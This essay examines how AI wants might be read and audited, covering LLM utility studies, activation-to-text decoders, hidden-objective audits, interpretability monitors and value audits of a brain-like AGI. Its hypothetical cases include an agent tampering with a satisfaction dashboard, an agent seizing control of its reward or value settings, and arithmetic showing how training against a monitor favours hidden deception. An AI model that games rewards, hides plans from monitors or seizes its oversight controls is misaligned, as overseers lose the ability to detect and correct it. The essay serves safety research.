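We can see what this requires from a simple formula in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their utilities:

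P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

If a model chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's utility is about 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73 per cent of the time, A's utility should be about 2 higher than C's, and the model should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. A model that usually chose C over A would have no consistent utility scale. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad made the same kind of check when they multiplied the exchange rates between three juices.

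Mazeika and colleagues ask whether LLMs only parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions, and they take the consistency of the models' choices as a sign of values. But a model could be consistent because the people who wrote its training text mostly agree about which outcomes are better. Hayden and Niv's objection also applies, since a utility function fitted to choices may only redescribe them. And unlike a monkey in the animal experiments, which gets the juice it chooses, a model answering a hypothetical question gets neither outcome, so its answer may not predict what it would do if the choice were real.

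The utilities could still provide the scale for training a decoder, as drops of juice do in experiments with monkeys. The experimenter would have to test the decoder on new topics and wordings, because a decoder that had only learned to recognise pleasant words would also do well on those it was trained on.

### Turning activity into text

All of these decoders can find only what the experimenter chose to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) published a method that doesn't need a target chosen in advance, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method starts with two copies of the LLM under study. The first learns to turn the activity of one layer into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into activity. Training rewards the pair for closely reproducing the original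 activity, on the principle that the second copy can rebuild it only if the description contains the relevant information.

The researchers measure success as

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activity)

which is 0 if the second copy always produces the average activity and 1 if it rebuilds the original perfectly. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so a fair amount of the activity never made it into the text.

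This training does not require the descriptions to be true, and some are false. For example, if a passage mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king whom the passage does not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

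The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. With a strong enough change, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another simple test, the same technique changed which responses the model expected to be rewarded. This is closer to a readout of value, but it concerns whether the model expects a reward, not how much it wants it.

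### Finding a hidden objective

A readout of what a model wants is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. Samuel Marks and colleagues addressed this by training a model to be misaligned on purpose, so they knew what an investigator should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents look for the root cause of this model's misbehaviour. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity found the cause more often than agents with other tools.

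They could also succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned, which agents in earlier work could not do. This matters because the data may not reveal a want that a model has acquired by accident. The test is still easier than a real audit in one respect, because the agents were looking for a problem that somebody had planted, whereas the auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

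### Monitors in use

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so someone who reads only what it writes could miss more of what led to its actions. Anthropic now runs monitors that inspect a model's internal activity while it is in use, and some of them are based on tools that translate this activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line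 of defence.

False descriptions and the rarity of serious misbehaviour are both likely to cause trouble. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of real problems and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless conversations. If 100 conversations in a million involve a real problem, the monitor will catch 90 of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

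## Auditing the wants of a PVLV-style AGI

An AGI built on PVLV and Rubicon would be easier to inspect than a language model in one respect, because its designers would have assigned some of its units to particular outcomes before training. They could then attempt a *value audit*, an inspection of the AGI's internal value signals to learn what it wants. The case for expecting an audit to work rests on four premises:

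- The AGI keeps its learned values in known places.
- The units in those places have labels that the designers chose.
- Those places account for what the AGI chooses.
- The readings stay accurate as the AGI goes on learning.

All four are fairly plausible for a simulated rat that looks for food and water, but harder to defend for an agent that understands reputations, budgets and software.

### Where the values would be

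Rubicon's designers know which connections link cues to outcomes and which predict the size and timing of a reward. A preference can be stored in the BLA or in the frontal areas, depending on how the model acquired it, so an auditor would have to read both. But the list of places to read is short, and anyone can check it against the code.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives a more general reason to expect values in a separate place. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, argues that brains store beliefs and desires in different parts and update them in different ways, which he calls a huge difference from language models. As a deliberately oversimplified picture, he treats desire as a linear function of the current thought:

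value = w·x

Here x is the activity of the units that represent the thought, and w is a list of learned weights. A linear decoder uses the same formula, but here the agent itself uses the result to decide what to do. If each US pool had its own list of weights, an auditor could in principle learn everything the agent valued by reading those lists.

Byrnes admires the 2020 version of PVLV but disagrees with its account of what the amygdala's zones represent. He thinks each zone should stand for a reaction, such as salivating or flinching, rather than an outcome. He also objects to the model's single dopamine signal. Because that signal has to train every reaction, the designers must decide in advance which reactions are good signs and which are bad.

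Byrnes's example is salivating at the prospect of salt, which means something good is coming if the animal is short of salt, but something bad if it has just eaten too much. He therefore puts the hypothalamus and brainstem between the amygdala and the dopamine cells, so that the value of each reaction depends on the body's needs. Jessica Mollick, the 2020 paper's first author, told him that information about the body can reach the ventral striatum through the prefrontal cortex, but he suspects the learning would still go wrong.

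Rubicon's drives address part of this objection, because a pool for salt could lead to action only when the animal needed salt. If Byrnes is right about the rest, an auditor would also have to read the fixed circuit that turns reactions into value. That should not be difficult in an AGI, because the designers would have written the circuit.

### Labelled pools and unlabelled concepts

The label on a pool identifies the outcome its designers built it for, which isn't necessarily what the agent has learned to pursue. Byrnes argues that people and brain-like AGIs can want only things they have concepts for. For example, someone can like football because "football" is a concept in their *world-model*, the brain's learned picture of how things are and how they work. They can't like, or plan to bring about, a pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would enjoy it once they encountered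 it.

An AGI's wants would therefore attach to concepts it had learned, which might not match ours. Some human concepts, such as ghosts, match nothing in the world. The designers would have labelled the value system's outputs but not its inputs.

The value of a future can also depend on how the agent thinks about it. Byrnes imagines a choice of prizes: five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five plates of middling quality. Some people might prefer the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because they get more, the middling plates to the fifteen because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the middling ones for the same reason. Nobody has run this exact experiment, but circular preferences like these would not fit on a single scale, and an auditor who tested only one comparison would get a misleading answer.

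### The dashboard

Suppose designers build an agent to help customers and give it a drive for approval. When a supervisor approves of the agent's work, the approval pool becomes active. The supervisors rely on a customer satisfaction score on a dashboard, and they approve when the score is high.

The agent sees the score from its first day, so the connection from "high score" to the approval pool soon reaches a weight of 0.9. Only later does the agent learn to recognise when it has really solved a customer's problem. The next time it solves a problem, the score is high and the supervisor approves. The score alone has already activated the approval pool to 0.9, so under Rubicon's BLA rule, with a rate of 0.5 and a trace of 1, both connections grow by

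0.5 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

The weights are now 0.95 for the score and 0.05 for the solved problem. Together they predict approval perfectly, so learning stops. This is another example of blocking, which Byrnes describes as a "finders keepers" quality of such learning.

| Situation | Activity of the approval pool before any approval |
|---|---|
| Problem solved, high score | 1.00 |
| Problem not solved, agent has altered the score | 0.95 |
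| Problem solved, dashboard broken | 0.05 |

An auditor who shows the agent an ordinary successful day will see strong activity in the approval pool and may conclude that the agent wants approval for good work. The activity reading is correct, but it would be almost the same if the agent had tampered with the dashboard. The auditor can discover that the agent wants the score only by examining the learned inputs to the pool.

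If the supervisors noticed the tampering and withheld their approval, the opposing layer would learn to suppress the score's value. If they didn't notice, they would keep giving approval. The score might also become a substitute for approval, as money does for the things it buys. *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* limits this to stimuli that reliably lead to a built-in outcome, but the dashboard meets that condition until someone tampers with it.

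The example makes the auditor's job easier by giving each concept a single input. In a large network, "high score" would probably be a pattern across thousands of units that also take part in other concepts. The auditor could find the units most strongly connected to the approval pool and still not know what they represented.

### Value predictors as a form of interpretability

Byrnes thinks the brain's own value system already performs part of an audit. In his account, the older parts of the brain can't interpret thoughts about paintings or tax law, so they rely on a set of predictors, each of which learns to estimate one fixed thing about the current thought, such as whether it will lead to a sweet taste. He calls this "ersatz interpretability", a crude substitute for understanding what a network is doing, because it covers only the questions someone has chosen in advance.

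If each drive has its own value predictor, the designers can see which drives make a plan attractive even if they don't understand the plan. Byrnes gives the example of a thinking strategy that an agent values because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, and so on through ten more steps to a built-in drive. The predictor for that drive would respond to the strategy itself. Engineers can give any network that learns from rewards, brain-like or not, a separate value estimate for each kind of reward.

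In the dashboard case, the predictors would correctly show that approval makes tampering attractive, but that isn't enough. Byrnes has suggested adding many more predictors, for instance one for each word in a 30,000-word dictionary, and using their outputs only for monitoring. A predictor for "dashboard" would then respond along with the approval pool. He guesses that even ten million predictors might add only 1 per cent to the computing needed, but says he doesn't know.

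The predictors would need labelled examples, perhaps videos in which people had marked each moment when someone was being honest, helpful or deceptive. Byrnes sees a serious problem with this approach, because a predictor trained on a video of Alice deceiving Bob might learn to recognise deception by other people but not respond when the AGI itself plans to deceive someone. The alternative is to let the AGI act and have people label what it does, but this could be dangerous and would make it hard to teach the difference between being dishonest and getting caught.

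### What else drives choice

An auditor who read only the US pools would miss some of what makes Rubicon act. Time and effort don't pass through the BLA, because they depend on the plan and not on a cue. If an agent avoided reporting to its supervisors because reports took effort, its US pools would show nothing unusual. The auditor would have to find the reason in the anterior cingulate cortex, where the units have no individual labels.

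Plans are even harder to audit. The documentation calls the representation of plans the least clear part of the framework, and suggests that an agent might change its plan midway while still expecting the same outcome. An agent could therefore start the day seeking approval by solving problems, switch to seeking it by altering the score, and produce the same reading in the approval pool throughout.

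Long-term aims may not appear as goals either. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience compares the active goal to one step on a journey, with the journey itself only as background that influences which step comes next. The documentation's example is someone who wants a PhD for the social standing it brings and has to turn that into wanting to write one paragraph today. An auditor might see that the person expected approval for writing the paragraph and learn nothing about the PhD.

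Habits can also bypass current wants. Seth Herd, who spent years modelling the brain with O'Reilly's group, mentions opening the fridge as he walks past, even when he isn't hungry. Reward signals also turn up in almost every part of the mouse brain, so an auditor can't assume that a list of value areas is complete just because each area on it carries a value signal.

An experiment can show how much the known places leave out. Suppose the agent chooses tasks with a visible score 90 per cent of the time, and would choose them 50 per cent of the time if it had no preference. The auditor disconnects "high score" from the approval pool, and the agent still chooses those tasks 80 per cent of the time. The share of the preference that depends on the connection is

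(90 − 80) / (90 − 50) = 0.25

Three-quarters of the preference must come from somewhere else, such as a habit or a frontal area. If the share had been close to 1, the auditor could be more confident that they had found the want, at least for this choice.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor should work on a copy of the agent with learning switched off. Otherwise the audit could extinguish some of the agent's learned values.

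The auditor also needs to reset the copy before each test. In Rubicon, the superior colliculus, which prompts the model to choose a goal, responds about 60 per cent less to a stimulus after its first appearance. A concept could therefore seem less attractive merely because the auditor had just shown it. An agent already pursuing a goal would also respond less, so each test should begin with no active goal.

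The auditor then presents a concept as a picture, description or simulated situation and records activity in every US pool, including the pools for bad outcomes and the opposing layers that hold extinction memories. A strong reading in the novelty pool means only that the agent is curious.

Next, the auditor repeats the test with different drives active and in different contexts, because an inactive drive or extinction in a particular setting can hide a want. Drives are easier to change in the AGI than in an animal, because in the framework that Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes, a drive is a number the auditor can set. The contexts might include working alone, under supervision, and with access to the dashboard's files.

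With 1,000 concepts, five drives that are each either on or off, and 10 contexts, the number of presentations is

1,000 × 2⁵ × 10 = 320,000

If each test takes a second, one copy of the agent would finish in 3.7 days, and a hundred copies would finish in under an hour. The total time rises quickly as the auditor tests more combinations.

| Design | Presentations | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
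| No drives, each of five drives alone, and all five together | 70,000 | 19 hours |
| Every combination of five drives | 320,000 | 3.7 days |
| Every combination of ten drives | 10.2 million | 119 days |
| Every pair of concepts, with every combination of five drives | 160 million | 5 years |

The design with the fewest tests would miss a want that appears only when, for example, two drives are on and the others are off. Concepts also need testing in pairs, because an agent might be indifferent to "supervisor away" and "dashboard unlocked" separately but strongly attracted to the two together. A hundred copies of the agent could finish five years of pair tests in about 18 days, but testing triples would take hundreds of times longer.

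After the presentations, the auditor inspects the weights, which can reveal a value that extinction has masked and show which inputs feed each pool. If the auditor can work out what those inputs represent, this is the step that shows whether the dashboard agent values good work or high scores.

The last step is to intervene and see whether the agent's choices change as the readings predict. The auditor might disconnect an input, silence a pool or change how much a drive counts. Byrnes points out that in a brain-like system a simple fixed formula could combine the drives, so changing the formula would immediately alter the agent's plans and long-term aims, without retraining. If the agent still checked the dashboard after the auditor set the weight of approval to zero, approval could not be its only reason for checking. But outside a test, an agent that cared about its present aims would have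 a reason to take control of that setting or keep people away from it.

None of this would show how often the audit misses something. To measure that, one team could secretly train known wants into a set of agents and ask another team to identify those wants, as researchers have done with hidden objectives in language models.

### Wants that no probe evokes

An audit of this kind tests only the concepts on its list. If an AGI has a million concepts, 20 of them carry a dangerous want, and the auditor picks 1,000 at random, the chance of including any of the 20 is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. A sensible auditor would instead start with the concepts most likely to cause trouble, such as the AGI's own reward signal, its supervisors' attention, copies of itself and the audit, but this would help only with wants that somebody had thought of.

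Searching the weights avoids part of this problem, because a connection exists even when nothing activates it. The auditor could rank the inputs to the approval pool by strength and investigate the top few hundred. But a want that depends on a combination of inputs might have no single strong connection, and the value of an unfamiliar combination may emerge only when the agent first thinks of it.

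Some wants don't exist until the agent has had a particular experience. Byrnes says that he has never taken cocaine and feels roughly indifferent to the idea, although he knows it would feel intense. He thinks the brain's value predictors learn from first-hand experience and hardly at all from reading about it. An audit of Byrnes now would therefore correctly find no desire for cocaine, but that finding would stop being accurate once he tried it.

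He concludes from this that a brain-like AGI would judge its plans by what it currently values, even if it knew that this differed from the reward it would receive. An auditor can't work out the AGI's wants from the designers' reward formula, because the formula shows what would train the AGI, and its wants depend on what it has already experienced.

### Means and ends

An agent might value a high score because the score brings approval, or it might have come to value the score for its own sake. The approval pool could give the same reading in both cases. The difference matters because people can correct the first kind of agent by showing it that the score no longer brings approval.

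One test borrows from the devaluation experiments. The auditor arranges for supervisors to stop looking at the dashboard, then offers the agent a choice between raising the score and doing something else. If the agent still works to raise the score, it may have come to want the score for its own sake. But telling the agent about the change may not be enough, because if Byrnes is right that such systems learn their values mainly from direct experience, the agent could understand that the score was useless and still feel drawn to it for a while.

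The auditor should therefore let a copy of the agent experience the change, with its learning switched on, and count the trials until it loses interest in the score. If the agent valued the score as a means to approval, the score should lose its appeal as approval repeatedly fails to follow. If the score has become a substitute for approval, the agent may treat a rise in the score as success and have no disappointment to learn from.

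### Choosing the goal instead of searching for it

Designers might avoid some of this searching by installing the goal themselves. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (Herd, 2024) proposes letting an AGI learn all kinds of concepts by any method and then selecting its goals from among them. The usual approach of rewarding good behaviour and hoping that good aims develop could produce an agent that values the dashboard.

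Byrnes has described a similar plan. The designers prompt the AGI to think about something they want it to value, such as doing what its operators ask. They check its internal activity to confirm that it is thinking about this. Then they greatly strengthen the connections from the active units to the *critic*, the part of a learning system that estimates how good things are. In Herd's account of the brain, the critic consists of the amygdala and related areas, and dopamine carries its output.

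This is easier than an audit in one way, because the designers only need to recognise a concept they asked for, while an auditor has to search for wants nobody specified. Herd also expects designers to get several attempts if they start with a system less capable than people and keep it isolated. He finds the approach very promising, but accepts that it would match human values only loosely and could fail if the system deceived its designers and their tools were too weak to detect it. Byrnes is mildly sceptical. He thinks the plan might turn out all right, but would like a strong reason to expect success before anyone tried it.

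One difficulty follows from the formula value = w·x. Strengthening the connections from a thought x adds a multiple of x to the weights, so the value of any other thought y changes too:

change in value of y = k(x·y)

where k is the size of the adjustment. Suppose "people are flourishing" activates units 1 to 4, "pictures of people flourishing" activates units 2 to 5, and every active unit has an activity of 1. With k = 2, the value of real flourishing rises by 8 and the value of the pictures rises by 6. Pictures are much easier to produce, so the agent might choose them. The designers would still have to audit the result, starting with concepts that overlap with the chosen one.

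### Audits of an agent that keeps learning

An audit describes the agent as it was when the auditor copied it. If the agent then learns 1,000 new concepts a week, testing them takes another 320,000 presentations every week, even if the values of the old concepts stay the same.

The agent's wants may change even if nobody touches the value system. Suppose a unit that responds to the customer satisfaction score has a strong connection to the approval pool. As the agent learns more, the unit starts responding to anything a supervisor looks at. No connection to the approval pool has changed, but the agent now wants to control everything its supervisors see. Byrnes worries about this kind of drift in an AGI whose designers have frozen its value predictors, because its world-model would keep changing until the predictors pointed at something unrelated to what the designers intended.

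Letting the predictors keep learning is also risky. Byrnes thinks an AGI whose values matched its reward signal perfectly would want the signal itself, and might seize control of its surroundings to stop anyone from interrupting the signal. He therefore wants the reward to shape the AGI's values without ever matching them completely, but doesn't claim to know how to do that.

An AGI might also influence what it learns to value. People can sometimes talk themselves into liking something by directing their attention at the right moments, and an AGI with access to its own software might edit the settings. Designers would need to repeat the audit after any large change in the agent's knowledge, and keep old copies to see which readings had changed.

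### Training against the readout

If designers discovered that their agent valued the dashboard, many AI safety researchers think it would be a serious mistake to train the agent until that reading disappeared. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that penalising unaligned thoughts also favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such readings "the most forbidden technique".

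This can happen even when a thought is encoded in only two units, a and b. Suppose a deceptive plan earns a reward of a + b and a monitor reads only a. At first a = 1 and b = 0, so the monitor reads 1. The designers then penalise high readings. If the network drops the plan, the reading and the reward both fall to 0. If it moves the thought to the other unit, so that a = 0 and b = 1, the reading falls to 0 but the reward stays at 1. Training therefore favours hiding the plan over dropping it.

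Byrnes agrees that this argument applies to language models but thinks it need not apply to a brain-like system, and he gives compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward signal. Yet most people don't learn to hide such beliefs from themselves.

His explanation is that reward changes desires, while beliefs change mainly when they fail to predict the world. In value = w·x, the monitor reads x and its output helps train w. A penalty can make a deceptive plan less attractive, but it doesn't directly reshape the plan into something the monitor can't detect.

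On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. If the agent already has a way of deceiving people that the monitor misses, and happens to try it, the reward will make it do so more often. Suppose honest work earns 6, undetected deception earns 10, and detected deception earns −10 after a penalty of 20. Even if the agent happens on undetected deception only once in 1,000 attempts, each success makes the next more likely. It could also learn undetected deception in small steps if partly hidden deception earned slightly more. Byrnes still considers the brain-like design much less obviously doomed, because the reward can't create the hidden plan directly.

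His argument is weaker for a value audit than for a monitor of beliefs. Rubicon's frontal areas learn largely by prediction, as he requires, but the US pools represent desires. If the designers penalised activity in the approval pool whenever the agent thought about the dashboard, they would be training the connections that the auditor reads. That might remove the want, or it might make the pool inactive while a habit or a frontal area sustained the same behaviour.

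Readers of Byrnes's post raised other doubts. One suggested that compassion survives because modelling other people's feelings accurately is useful in many ways. Byrnes replied that the model could stay accurate but lose its connection to desire, which he thinks happens often. For example, he suspects that some autistic people learn in childhood to avoid attending to things, such as eye contact, that set off overwhelming social reactions, and so can know that someone is angry without the usual emotional reaction. Another reader doubted that the brain has any such detector for something as complicated as caring about other minds. A third wondered whether engineers could restrict these updates to the parts of a language model that hold its desires, but noted that such parts may not exist.

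A similar disagreement arose over Goodfire, an interpretability company that wants to use what it learns about a model's internals to guide training. Its method divides each training update into meaningful components and applies only some of them. A reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) objects that this would work only if people correctly interpreted every component, because otherwise the training pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand.

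Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. He distinguishes methods that calculate exactly how to change the network to lower a monitor's reading from methods in which the reading only affects a reward. The first kind gives training stronger guidance on how to defeat the monitor. He is also less worried about a monitor that stays fixed during training, because researchers could probably build a new one afterwards. If they keep updating the monitor to catch up with the network, the network may end up with thoughts that no such monitor can read.

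Critics in the discussion replied that designers need some measurement that is never used in training, for the same reason that a decoder must be tested on data it has not seen. One critic also expected reward-based training to be worse than Nanda thinks, because it might teach a network to evade monitors in general, not just the one used in training. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many tools, that breaking one may leave others intact, and that experiments should settle the matter.

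*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would allow such training under strict conditions. Developers must not train the system to be more capable during or after it, since the system could relearn the bad behaviour in a form that is harder to detect. They must run their safety evaluations on the version from before this training and trust the new version no more than the old one. The developers of a PVLV-style AGI could add their own condition, using some readouts in training and reserving others, such as the dictionary predictors, for the audit.

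Even designers who never train on an audit can weaken it by retrying until an agent passes. Suppose the audit passes every agent that has no dangerous wants and, by mistake, 10 per cent of those that do. If half of all agents are safe, about 9 per cent of those that pass will be dangerous. If the training method is poor and only 2 in 100 agents are safe, the audit will pass those 2 and about 10 of the other 98, so about 83 per cent of the agents that pass will be dangerous. Designers whose agents keep failing the audit should therefore change the training method rather than train another agent the same way and test again.
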